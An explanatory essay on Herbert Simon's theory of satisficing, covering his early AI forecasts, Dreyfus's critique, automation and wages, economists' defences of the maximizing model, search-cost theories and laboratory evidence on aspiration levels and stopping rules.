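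The forecast about music is harder to score because it depends on critics' judgment. In 1957 Simon could already cite the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, whose compositions a "competent judge" had called aesthetically interesting. Forty years later, an audience in Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach, which is a success if passing for Bach counts as aesthetic value.

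Psychologists adopted computer models, but most of their theories still describe behaviour in words. The second half of Simon's forecast is loose enough to cover some of these theories, since describing memory as storing and retrieving information uses the language of programs.

*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports that Simon said in a 1994 interview that all his forecasts had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. He was right about chess, since the ten years he had predicted turned out to be forty, ending in 1997, but he judged his forecast about psychology too generously.

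### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". McSweeney dates it to 1965, the year Simon published *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the sources of early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. The forecast failed whether its deadline was 1985 or 1980.

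In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon similarly predicted that machines would be able to perform "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". He expected the brain to be easier to replace than the body. He wrote that he would be surprised if computers could not match human problem-solving within a decade, but that engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs". This ordering has held up far better than the dates. AI systems can now do a good deal of office work, while robots still have trouble working in an ordinary kitchen.

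Some of Simon's colleagues were as hopeful as he was. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and believed Simon agreed. Opinion had shifted by 1972. Muehlhauser reports that in a survey that year of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

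### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus thought the disappointments of the early 1960s had a common cause. He argued that people use three kinds of information processing that nobody can program on a digital computer. They keep a mass of possibly relevant facts at the edge of their attention. They see which features of a problem are essential before they start to solve it. And they tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as precise as the task requires.

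His example of the first is a bet on a horse. The bettor usually looks at age, jockey and past results, but the result may depend on whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes lose a bet that a sensible person would win. Ambiguity causes trouble even in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who is attacking and whether a forced mate is near, but to judge those things the program must already know which pieces are in danger.

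Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and gave a forecast of his own for each:

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | word-by-word translation, nonsense syllables | good |
| Everyday, non-formal activity | riddles, understanding natural language | none |
| Simple formal systems | noughts and crosses, draughts, elementary logic | good |
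| Complex formal systems | chess, go | slight |

He accused Simon's group of treating success in the easy areas as evidence about the hard ones. He also noted that programs without heuristics, such as Wang's theorem prover, had done at least as well as heuristic programs wherever anyone had compared them.

Dreyfus's remarks on needs also bear on satisficing. The chooser in Simon's 1955 model begins by deciding which outcomes are satisfactory. Dreyfus replied, in effect, that people often can't do this, because they have a vague sense that something is wrong and find out what they needed only when some action relieves it. Simon's paper partly allowed for this by letting experience change the pay-offs, but in his programs, a programmer specified what counted as a solution before the program ran.

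Simon dismissed the report as garbage and resented seeing RAND's name on it. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, answered it in more detail. In The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he defended Simon against charges he considered defamatory. He also objected that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none could exist. This is a fair criticism of Dreyfus's verdict on chess, which Deep Blue refuted without anything like fringe consciousness.

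Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but found Dreyfus largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer running programs of the kind then in use. The distinction matters because language models now translate and answer riddles on digital hardware, which Dreyfus had ruled out, but they do so without rules that people wrote down. They learned from examples, and their abilities are spread over huge numbers of simple parts. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that language and pattern recognition might need a machine whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". Simon was right that computers could do these things, but it took methods other than the 1950s heuristic search that Dreyfus had criticized.

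### Machines, jobs and wages

Simon didn't expect mass unemployment, even if machines could do any work. According to a contributor to The New York Review of Books, Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative.

Simon relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. He wrote that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, the share of bookkeepers in the workforce should fall and that of stenographers should rise. An hour of computer time saves 1,000 hours of human work in bookkeeping but only 100 in dictation. By the same reasoning, he expected computers to take over executives' investment decisions, while executives would still handle grievances. He thought people would move into maintenance, design and personal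 service, and that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

Langlois judged in 2002 that these predictions had held up remarkably well. He expected machines to remain narrow specialists because simplifying a machine's surroundings is usually cheaper than building a flexible machine. Railway companies, for instance, laid tracks rather than design locomotives that could climb over rocks. The case for narrow machines has weakened now that one AI model can write, translate and program.

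Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but not how much the job pays. If an hour of computer time costs $500, machine dictation costs $5 for each hour of a stenographer's work that it replaces, and she can keep her job at $3 an hour. If computer time falls to $50, she has to work for less than 50 cents an hour, which she can't live on, even though she still has a comparative advantage in dictation.

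Simon dealt with wages separately in the first chapter of *The Shape of Automation*, where he asked what had become of the horses. When demand for them fell, their numbers soon fell too, which need not happen with people. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out his model. The economy makes a single good, which people can consume or use as capital. Competition leaves no profit, so that

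w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

where w is the wage, a the labour and b the capital needed for one unit of the good, and r the interest rate. Suppose that goods worth $100 take three hours of work and $50 of capital, at 10 per cent interest. The capital costs $55, which leaves $45 for labour, or $15 an hour. New techniques change the wage as follows:

| Technique | Hours | Capital | Interest | Hourly wage |
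|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | $50 | 10% | $15.00 |
| Saves labour | 2.5 | $50 | 10% | $18.00 |
| Saves capital | 3 | $40 | 10% | $18.67 |
| Replaces labour with capital | 2 | $60 | 10% | $17.00 |
| The same, after interest rises | 2 | $60 | 20% | $14.00 |

As long as interest stays at 10 per cent, the wage can only go up. Firms adopt a technique only if it costs less than the old one at current wages, and competition for workers then turns the saving into higher wages. Simon saw that wages can fall, as in the last row, if the new technique needs so much more capital that interest rises sharply.

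Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning rediscovered the result in 2019 and extended it to several goods and types of worker. In their version, average wages rise if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, but some groups of workers may still lose. The economist Ben Moll commented on Digitopoly that the result failed when he and two colleagues assumed that the supply of capital is not perfectly elastic. The result therefore depends heavily on Simon's assumption of a constant interest rate.

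His equation also assumes that every technique needs some labour. A machine that turned $80 of capital into $100 of goods with no labour would earn 25 per cent, so nobody would lend for less. At that rate the old technique's capital would cost $62.50, leaving workers $12.50 an hour. If the machine needed only $60 of capital, it would earn 67 per cent, and the old technique would pay workers about $5.60 an hour. Simon forecast machines that could do any work a person can do, and such machines would need no labour, so his reassurance about wages is weakest for them.

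The economist Robert Heilbroner objected in a 1966 review that people would run out of things to want. Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes his arithmetic. Simon expected an average family income of $28,000 soon after 2000, and at the same rate of growth it would reach $224,000 in a century. Heilbroner doubted that demand would have no ceiling. Simon answered in The New York Review of Books that people, given a little warning, would think of reasonable ways to spend the money. He added that after half a century of rapid technical progress, unemployment in America was below 4 per cent and falling. This was good evidence about machines that replace some kinds of work, but it could not show what would happen with machines that replace every kind, because none had ever existed.

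### What Simon said about danger

In the same letter Simon called automation a "bogeyman" that drew worry away from "real problems" such as population, poverty and the bomb. He was dismissing an economic danger, and he assumed that people would decide what the machines were for. He had written in 1960 that predicting we will be able to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them".

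The British mathematician I. J. Good went further than Simon. He wrote in 1959 that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science. Simon expected that people would still design the organization and maintain the system that does the work.

Simon did not suggest in any of these arguments that machines would be safer if they satisficed. He had offered satisficing as a theory of choice. The opening line of the 1953 draft, which McSweeney quotes, describes a model for "organisms of limited computational ability", and the chess program used an acceptance level to save computing time. Alignment researchers later proposed satisficing as a safeguard. That use needs a different justification because, on Simon's reasoning, there would be little reason for a computer to stop at the first good option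 if it could easily compare them all.

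## The economists' case for the maximizer and Simon's reply

Economists could model firms and consumers as maximizers without believing that anyone did the calculations, and their best arguments were reasons the model might work even if nobody did.

### Selection among firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that a firm cannot set out to maximize profit when the future is uncertain. Suppose one product will earn either $100,000 or nothing, with equal chances, and another will earn either $40,000 or $50,000. The first has the higher average, but the second will earn more if the first earns nothing. The firm can prefer one spread of outcomes to the other, but it can't follow the rule "choose the larger profit" because it doesn't know which product will earn more.

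Alchian thought economists could still make predictions if they looked at which firms survive. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later. If the petrol stations move to another road, the remaining traffic will be there instead, although no traveller has changed route.

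The same reasoning works for wages. Suppose two firms each sell goods worth $1,000 a week:

| | Hours of work | Other costs | Profit at $10 an hour | Profit at $16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with more workers | 40 | $400 | $200 | −$40 |
| Firm with more machines | 20 | $650 | $150 | $30 |

If the wage rises to $16, the firm with more workers eventually closes, and the average labour used to produce $1,000 of goods falls from 30 hours to 20. A theory of maximizing firms also predicts that higher wages lead to less labour and more machinery. Yet both owners could truthfully say that they never adjust their workforce to wages. In 1946 the economist Richard Lester had used similar answers from businessmen to argue against marginal analysis, which assumes that firms expand until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from it. Fritz Machlup had defended marginal analysis, and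 Alchian believed that standard economic tools could explain Lester's facts.

But selection favours the best of the firms that exist, which may not be the best possible. Alchian insisted that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, and these may be far from the maximum, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. A method that would earn $200 at the new wage makes no difference if nobody tries it. Alchian's market resembles Simon's two-valued pay-off, since a firm either covers its costs or does not. Under perfect competition, prices would fall until only the cheapest method broke even, but Alchian called the assumption of perfect competition very implausible.

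Firms also copy successful rivals and learn by trial and error. Alchian doubted that these methods lead to the optimum either. He compared a firm that improves in small steps to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, the firm can't tell whether its last step was an improvement. Sidney Winter, who later developed an evolutionary theory of the firm, objected that rivals can hardly copy a success that nobody achieved deliberately. He added that weak competition does little to eliminate less successful firms.

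*One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that evolutionary economists and defenders of maximization both claim Alchian's paper as support for their views. Alchian allowed in a footnote that his argument might explain why models of maximizing firms predict well. But he warned of the dangers of this reading, and the rest of his paper supports the evolutionary economists.

### The as-if defence

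Milton Friedman's 1953 version of the as-if defence was stronger. He argued that economists may treat firms as maximizers if this predicts their behaviour well enough, however the firms actually decide. His example was an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the geometry and could calculate the angles. The player may have no idea how he does it, but he would not be an expert if his shots were very different from the calculated ones. Friedman thought that firms that stay in business similarly act much as if they were maximizing, partly because firms that don't tend to fail. He also thought that asking businessmen how they decide was about as useful as asking very old people why they have lived so long.

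Pricing shows how strong this defence can be. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that firms often set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their average cost. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, called this a "heretical proposition", because in economic theory firms compared marginal cost with marginal revenue. But suppose a shirt costs $10 to make, however many the firm makes, and sales fall by about 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. The most profitable price is then $15, so a firm that always adds 50 per cent to its average cost sets the same price as a maximizer.

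Other economists doubted that studying decisions would be useful. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) quoted a 1952 comment by Edward Mason, who lacked confidence in the "marked superiority, for purposes of economic analysis" of the newer, behavioural concept of the firm. Friedman likewise asked only for predictions "good enough for the purpose in hand". Simon remarked that such economists believed businessmen maximize but were satisficers about their own theories.

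Friedman compared his method to the law of falling bodies. The formula for a fall in a vacuum is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air. Simon replied that the formula works only where air matters so little that the assumption of a vacuum is nearly true. Nobody would use it to predict how a heavy body sinks in molasses. Friedman's answer was that air pressure of 15 pounds per square inch is negligible for a ball but not for a feather, and that we learn this by testing the formula's predictions.

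Both men thus accepted that the maximizer is a good model only in some conditions. They disagreed about whether watching people decide helps to identify those conditions, and Simon had the better case. Suppose shirt buyers become less sensitive to price, so that sales fall by only 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. The best price is now $20. A firm that still sets its price by adding half to its cost charges $15 and earns 11 per cent less than it could. An economist who knows the firm's rule can predict this mistake, while one who knows only that its past prices were optimal will expect $20. Simon pointed out that economists could observe decisions directly, second by second if they wanted, instead of relying on aggregate figures.

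### What the evidence could decide

Friedman also defended the maximizer on the grounds that economists had applied it to countless problems and its implications had repeatedly survived testing. Simon replied that most of the facts supporting it fit other theories just as well.

Simon's best evidence came from Gary Becker, who was not a critic of maximizing. In 1962 Becker showed that under many rules of choice, including irrational ones, people buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose shoppers with $60 each divide their money between apples and pears at random. On average they spend $30 on apples, which buys 30 apples at $1 each. If the price doubles, the same $30 buys 15. An economist who only wants to know whether a tax will reduce sales can therefore safely assume that shoppers maximize, but a correct prediction is not evidence that they do.

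Some market data seemed to count against the standard theory. In that theory, competition is stable only if a firm's average costs rise again beyond a certain size, but studies of many industries found that costs stayed level or kept falling. The theory also needs special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed to explain why executives earn more in larger companies. Simon explained the higher pay by a custom that fixes the ratio between a manager's salary and those of the people directly below. Larger companies have more levels, so the salary at the top is higher. He believed that no aggregate data required a theory of maximizing, but admitted that proving this would take a much longer review than he could give in a lecture.

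The as-if defence fails more clearly when people's choices are measurably worse than a maximizer's. In one experiment Simon described, subjects earn a reward each time they correctly guess the next symbol in a random sequence where 70 per cent of the symbols are of one kind. Someone who always guesses the common symbol is right 70 per cent of the time. Most subjects look for a pattern and guess each symbol about as often as it occurs, so they are right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists at RAND.

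A defender of maximizing could say that little was at stake and that no competition was eliminating bad guessers. But Simon also cited a study in which Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found equally large departures from expected utility among people deciding whether to insure against floods. Friedman's survival argument is much weaker for households than for firms, because a household that chooses badly doesn't go out of business.

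### Search as a cost

In 1961 George Stigler brought search into the theory of maximizing. He imagined that half of all sellers charge $2 for a good and half charge $3, and that a buyer has to ask a seller to learn its price.

| Sellers visited | Expected lowest price | Saving from the last visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | – |
| 2 | $2.25 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $2.125 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $2.0625 | 6.25 cents |

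If each visit costs the buyer 10 cents in time and trouble, she should visit three sellers, because a fourth visit would cost more than it saves. Like Simon's chooser, she ignores most of the market, but she does so because it is optimal.

Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many sellers to visit, which Lippman (2016), in *Search and the development of the economics of information*, calls fixed sample search. She would visit two more sellers even if the first one charged $2. She would do better to decide after each visit whether to continue, which would make her look very much like a satisficer.

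Take the shopper who buys the first pair of jeans that fits and costs no more than $60. Suppose every pair fits, prices are equally likely to be anywhere between $40 and $80, and each visit to a shop costs her $5. If the best price so far is R, the next shop has a chance of (R − 40)/40 of being cheaper, and the average saving is then (R − 40)/2. Another visit is worth exactly what it costs when

(R − 40)² / 80 = 5

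which gives an R of $60. At any higher price she should keep looking, and at any lower price she should buy. The table compares this threshold with some others, assuming that she never runs out of shops.

| Highest price she accepts | Average visits | Average price paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4 | $45 | $65 |
| $60 | 2 | $50 | $60 |
| $70 | 1.3 | $55 | about $62 |
| any price | 1 | $60 | $65 |

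The best stopping rule is therefore a threshold, like the acceptance price of Simon's well-informed house seller. A shopper who follows Simon's rule with a standard of $60 makes the same purchases as a maximizer who has worked out the best stopping rule. This is the strongest argument that satisficing is only maximizing with search costs included. Giarlotta and Petralia argue more generally that adding the cost of computation to the utility function restores the standard maximization problem, and they suggest that this is one reason Simon's ideas were slow to influence economics.

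*We Are Optimizers* extends the argument to philosophers who defend satisficing as rational in its own right. If a person has a good reason to prefer the merely satisfactory option, such as saving herself trouble, then that option is the best in that respect, and she is optimizing when she takes it.

Simon accepted the mathematics and said he had shown the same equivalence before Stigler, with the house seller. His objection, as in 1955, was that the agent doesn't know the figures. The shopper's $60 threshold is right only for the prices and search cost assumed above. If prices actually run from $60 to $100, the best threshold is $80, and if she holds out for less than $60 she will search forever. Simon's satisficer may know just as little and also start at $60, but she raises her limit after a few failures.

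Simon also thought that theories like Stigler's made the agent's task harder. Besides estimating its demand and cost curves, a firm now had to estimate what it would gain and lose by estimating them more accurately. These theories treated the cost of information as part of the agent's environment, like the price of steel, and still assumed that the agent could calculate without limit.

### Deciding how long to decide

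Suppose the shopper tries to find the right threshold before she sets out. She could phone some shops to learn the range of prices. Each call takes time, so she has to decide how many to make. That depends on how much money a better estimate would save her, which she could also investigate, and so on. Whenever she tries to find the best way to decide, she faces another decision of the same kind. Winter and others used this regress argument against the idea that search costs can be fitted into a theory of optimal choice. *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988) cites two of Winter's papers from the 1970s.

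One reply is that the stakes soon become too small to matter. In the table above, any threshold between $50 and $70 costs her at most $5 more than the best one, so finding the best one can't be worth $10 of her time. This is sensible, but only someone who already knows the prices can draw up the table, so a shopper who doesn't know them must guess that further thought is not worth the effort.

Lin (2014) observes that people do stop at some point. The philosophical problem is to explain what makes stopping there rational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, proposes judging a decision separately from the deliberation behind it. On this view, the shopper can deliberate sensibly and still make a choice that is not the best. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, reports that most writers after Simon agree that a rational person need not optimize. He uses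 the regress, among other arguments, to ask whether optimizing is always rational.

The regress can also be a problem for Simon's side. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd and their colleagues used it to argue against optimization and recommended simple rules of thumb instead. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, objected that a person who has several rules of thumb has to decide which to use, and then how to decide that. A satisficer who asks whether $60 is the best possible standard faces the same regress as the maximizer. She avoids it only if she bases the standard on something else, such as what she paid last time, and does not require it to be the best. In that case, nothing guarantees that the standard is a good one.

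The regress therefore refutes the claim that a person could work out the best choice while accounting for all the time, effort and money that deciding takes. It doesn't refute the as-if defence, because a shopper who got her $60 figure from habit or a friend will buy the same jeans as one who calculated it.

### When choices look the same

Even a satisficer with a badly chosen threshold can look like a perfectly consistent maximizer. Suppose an office worker walks down a street with three cafés and always passes them in the same order: a grill, which is worth 4 to her, then a noodle bar, worth 6, and then a bakery, worth 9. She goes into the first one that is worth at least 5. If only one café is open, she eats there. An observer who knows nothing about these values or her rule records what she does on days when different cafés are open:

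| Open | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Grill, noodle bar, bakery | noodle bar |
| Grill, noodle bar | noodle bar |
| Grill, bakery | bakery |
| Noodle bar, bakery | noodle bar |

Economists call choices rationalizable if the person always picks the option that comes highest in one fixed ranking, as Giarlotta and Petralia explain. These choices are rationalizable because they fit someone who likes the noodle bar best, the bakery second and the grill least. The observer can assign the cafés utilities of 3, 2 and 1 and predict every lunch correctly.

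This method works for any number of options as long as the chooser's threshold and the order in which she meets the options stay fixed. The observer ranks the satisfactory options first, in that order, and the unsatisfactory ones below them. If no option is satisfactory and she settles for the best one, the observer ranks them by their value to her.

But his ranking doesn't match what she likes. She would enjoy the bakery more than the noodle bar, and the only reason she doesn't eat there is that it comes later in her walk. If he used his data to choose a café for her free lunch, he would choose the wrong one.

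His predictions also fail when the order of the cafés or her threshold changes. If her office moves to the other end of the street, she passes the bakery first and eats there, although the same three cafés are open. If a run of good lunches raises her threshold to 7, she walks past the noodle bar. No single ranking of the three cafés fits both the old choices and the new ones. A defender can say that she now values a short walk, or that her tastes have changed, but if he adopts a new utility function after each surprise, the claim that she maximizes no longer rules anything out. Finding out how she searches is more informative, and later experimenters studied search this way by recording each step.

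### Substantive and procedural rationality

In the 1970s Simon named the two ideas of rationality behind the dispute. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to a person's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. He thought that economists had mostly studied substantive rationality and psychologists procedural rationality, and that this helped explain why they took so little notice of each other.

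Simon's example of substantive rationality is choosing the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Given the prices and the requirements, there is one right answer, and it depends on nothing in the eater's mind except the goal. A student of procedural rationality would ask how a person or a computer finds that diet and how much work it takes.

The difference matters most when the right answer exists but is too hard to find. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion possible routes, and checking them all at a million a second would take some 1,900 years. Simon concluded that a useful theory of such problems is one about efficient ways to find good routes. Mathematicians have since used cleverer methods to find the shortest routes through thousands of cities, but no known method solves every large case quickly.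 What counts as a good procedure therefore changes as methods improve, even though the shortest route doesn't.

Simon saw the same need in business. After the Second World War, large American companies invited young economists to spend a month or more in their offices. The economists learned that businessmen needed a way to find out what another dollar of advertising or research would bring in, not advice to equate marginal cost with marginal revenue.

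Simplicity doesn't settle whether maximizing or satisficing is the better theory. Economists sometimes defended the maximizer with Occam's razor, the principle of accepting the simplest theory that works. Simon replied that the maximizing theory is shorter to state but assumes far more about the mind.

Satisficing reduces to maximizing as far as substantive rationality is concerned. An observer who knows the prices and the cost of search can work out the best threshold, and a satisficer who happens to use it does as well as anyone could. Even if her threshold is poor, the observer can find a utility function that fits her choices as long as the threshold and the order of search don't change.

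The reduction fails as a description of how the shopper decides, because she doesn't weigh the costs and benefits of another visit and usually lacks the information to do it. It also fails as a claim that satisficers must be minimizing their total costs, because nothing in Simon's rule makes her limit $60 rather than $50 or $70. Whether the limit ends up near $60 depends on how people set their aspiration levels and how quickly they change them.

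## How people set and move their aspiration levels: the experimental evidence

Simon said that aspirations rise with success and fall with failure, but not by how much. Two of his colleagues at Carnegie, Richard Cyert and James March, proposed a formula for firms in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963):

next goal = a₁ × last goal + a₂ × own last result + a₃ × last result of comparable firms

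where the three weights add up to 1. Suppose a van dealer starts with a goal of 100 sales a month and uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Month | Goal | Own sales | Comparable firms | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 90 | no |
| 2 | 92 | 90 | 90 | no |
| 3 | 91 | 100 | 90 | yes |
| 4 | 93.5 | 100 | 110 | yes |

The goal for month 5 is 98.75. In month 4 the dealer sells less than comparable firms but still counts the month as a success, because the goal rises slowly when half of it comes from the previous month's goal.

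If the dealer sells 90 vans every month while the others sell 110, the goal settles at 98 and the dealer misses it every time. In Cyert and March's theory, failure prompts a firm to search for better methods, so this dealer keeps searching. Without the comparison with other firms, the goal would sink to 90 and the search would stop.

In that case the formula reduces to

next goal = last goal + a₂ × (own last result − last goal)

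Psychologists had already described this pattern for individuals, and *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (van Baal, 2026) reports that studies of organizations support a version of it. But Holt used the same rule to forecast sales at the paint factory. A maximizing manager who recorded his best forecast as his goal would produce the same figures. A good fit between the formula and a firm's goals therefore can't show that the firm satisfices.

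### Several goals at once

Cyert and March's formula moves one goal at a time. In 1962 the German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published a theory for people with several goals and no common scale for them, which Selten restated in 1998 as aspiration adaptation theory. The chooser divides each goal into steps, ranks the goals by urgency and knows which one she would give way on first. She then proceeds like this:

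1. If she can't reach all her present levels together, she lowers the goal she would give way on first by one step, and repeats this until she can.
2. She then raises the most urgent goal that can go up by a step without putting the others out of reach, and repeats this until none can.

Take a baker who cares about profit, in steps of $100 a week, and free evenings. The more evenings she takes off, the less she can earn:

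| Free evenings a week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly profit | $1,200 | $1,100 | $1,000 | $800 | $500 |

If she starts out wanting $1,000 and three free evenings, she has to give something up. She ends with $1,000 and two evenings if she lowers her goal for evenings first, or $800 and three evenings if she lowers her profit goal first. If she had started with goals of $700 and one evening and considered profit more urgent, she would have raised her profit goal to $1,100 and stayed at one evening.

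In all three cases the baker stops where she can't improve on one goal without giving up some of the other. This makes her more demanding than the job seeker in Simon's 1955 model, who might take one job although another was better in every respect. But the baker also has to know more, since she has to tell whether each step is possible.

A maximizer with a fixed ranking of these combinations would end at the same one wherever she started. An experimenter could therefore test the theory by giving people different starting goals. The test would be less conclusive if working out each step took effort, because a maximizer might also stop close to where she began.

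### Stated goals in the laboratory

In 1944 Lewin and his co-authors reviewed the early experimental work on aspiration levels. As van Baal summarizes it, people usually raised their goals after a success and lowered them after a failure, but tended to keep them above what they achieved. Their first goal depended on their experience with similar tasks, how difficult the task seemed and what other people had scored. The last of these is also the third term in Cyert and March's formula.

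These studies support Simon's claim about the direction in which aspirations move. But the ring-thrower isn't searching, so never has to decide when to stop, and can name any goal without penalty. So the studies can't distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer who accounts for the time, effort and money that searching takes.

Siegel (1957) tried to connect the aspiration level to utility by placing it at the upper end of the largest gap between neighbouring results on a person's utility scale. Suppose a student values the grades F, D, C, B and A at 0, 1, 3, 8 and 10. The largest gap is between C and B, so her aspiration level is a B. This lets researchers find a person's aspiration level without asking for it. But it also makes the level a feature of the utility function, so a student who maximizes expected utility can have one too.

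Later economists deliberately modeled such maximizers. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than 60 years of research, describes a model by Diecidue and van de Ven. It starts with an option's expected utility, adds a bonus for the probability of reaching the aspiration level and subtracts a penalty for the probability of missing it. People who behave this way care about a target, but they still compare all the options.

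### Recording a search as it happens

To test Simon's stopping rule, an experimenter needs to know which options people rejected before making their choice. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) derived the pattern that a person's provisional choices must follow if she examines options one by one and stops at the first that meets her threshold. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) then recorded the provisional choices of students at New York University for *Search and Satisficing*.

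The students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written out in words as a sum with three additions and subtractions in the easy version and seven in the hard one. A student could always find the best option by working out every sum, but this took time. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices, missed the best option in almost 38 per cent of them and lost $3.12 a round on average. With 40 hard sums, they missed it 65 per cent of the time.

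For the main experiment, with 76 students, the researchers changed how they paid. The computer picked a random moment in a two-minute round, and the researchers paid the student for the option she had selected at that moment. She learned the moment only after the round, so it was in her interest to switch to a better option as soon as she found one.

When students switched, they nearly always switched to a higher amount, as they would if they worked out one sum at a time. Caplin and colleagues estimated the amount at which students in each version stopped searching. With easy sums, this threshold was $9.54 for lists of 10, $11.18 for lists of 20 and $15.54 for lists of 40. A single threshold for each version correctly described about 86 per cent of the decisions to stop or continue with easy sums and about 78 per cent with hard ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

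Two other explanations fit the results less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a large amount early would have kept searching, but they stopped. If students had worked out every sum but made mistakes, they would have switched to lower amounts far more often than they did.

A maximizer with search costs also stops at a threshold, so Caplin and colleagues compared the students' thresholds with the best possible ones. The students had seen a graph of how the amounts were distributed. Most were small, with an average of $4, and the chance of exceeding a given amount fell off exponentially. If a student already holds an option worth R dollars, working out one more sum gains her, on average, about

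4 × e^(−R/4) dollars

and she should stop when this is less than the effort is worth to her. The number of options on the list doesn't appear in the formula, so a maximizer should have the same threshold for lists of 10 and 40. The next table gives the students' thresholds in the ordinary version, and the cost per sum that would make each threshold optimal.

| Options | Threshold, easy sums | Implied cost per sum | Threshold, hard sums | Implied cost per sum |
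|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | 32 cents | $8.41 | 48 cents |
| 20 | $11.73 | 21 cents | $8.39 | 49 cents |
| 40 | $16.38 | 6 cents | $10.39 | 29 cents |

The students accepted less when the sums were harder, as a maximizer would. But maximizing can explain their thresholds for easy sums only if the same kind of sum took five times as much effort on a short list as on a long one. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students brought a habit from everyday life, where looking at more options also teaches people what is available. They may instead have aimed for what a list was likely to contain. The best of 10 such amounts averages about $11.70, and the best of 40 about $17.10.

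Because students were paid for a random moment in the round, the researchers could run a further test. As a round goes on, it becomes more likely that the moment has already passed and that more searching will earn nothing, so a maximizer should accept less and less. The researchers looked for pairs of rounds in which the students' decisions to stop or continue implied that one amount was worth more than another. When they assumed a falling threshold, 32 per cent of these implications were wrong, compared with 24 per cent when they assumed a fixed one. They found little sign that students lowered their thresholds during a round.

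This is the best laboratory evidence that people satisfice rather than maximize with search costs. But the thresholds are averages for groups of students, and some individuals fitted them poorly. The thresholds were also somewhat lower under the random-moment payment in four of the six versions, as the maximizing model predicts.

Other records of search are less decisive. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure. The participants were good at choosing the best item they had looked at, and their stopping rule had features of both optimal search and satisficing. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, lists two predictions that researchers can check against a record of what a person looked at and in what order. A satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she has looked at all of them,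 and the better her best option so far, the less likely she should be to continue. Stigler's shopper, who decides in advance how many sellers to visit, would often fail the first test. But a maximizer who knows how prices are distributed and decides after each visit whether to go on would pass both.

### When people don't know what to expect

Caplin and colleagues could calculate the best threshold because they had told the students how the amounts were distributed. Artinger and colleagues call this risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They contrast it with uncertainty, where people can't list everything that might happen. They find that researchers who study satisficing under risk and those who study it under uncertainty have largely ignored each other's work.

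Simon's idea is difficult to test. Researchers can best tell a satisficer from a maximizer under risk, where they can work out what a maximizer would do, but Simon expected people to satisfice mainly when they lack the information needed to work that out. Artinger and colleagues also report that people who can learn from experience come close to the optimal stopping rule under risk, which supports the economists' model.

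Even under risk, researchers can mistake what people are aiming for. In the "secretary problem", applicants arrive one at a time and an employer can't recall anyone she has rejected. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, she should reject the first 37 per cent and then take the first who beats them all. People in experiments usually stop earlier, but that doesn't show they are satisficing. An employer who wants the applicant she hires to be as good as possible on average should also stop earlier.

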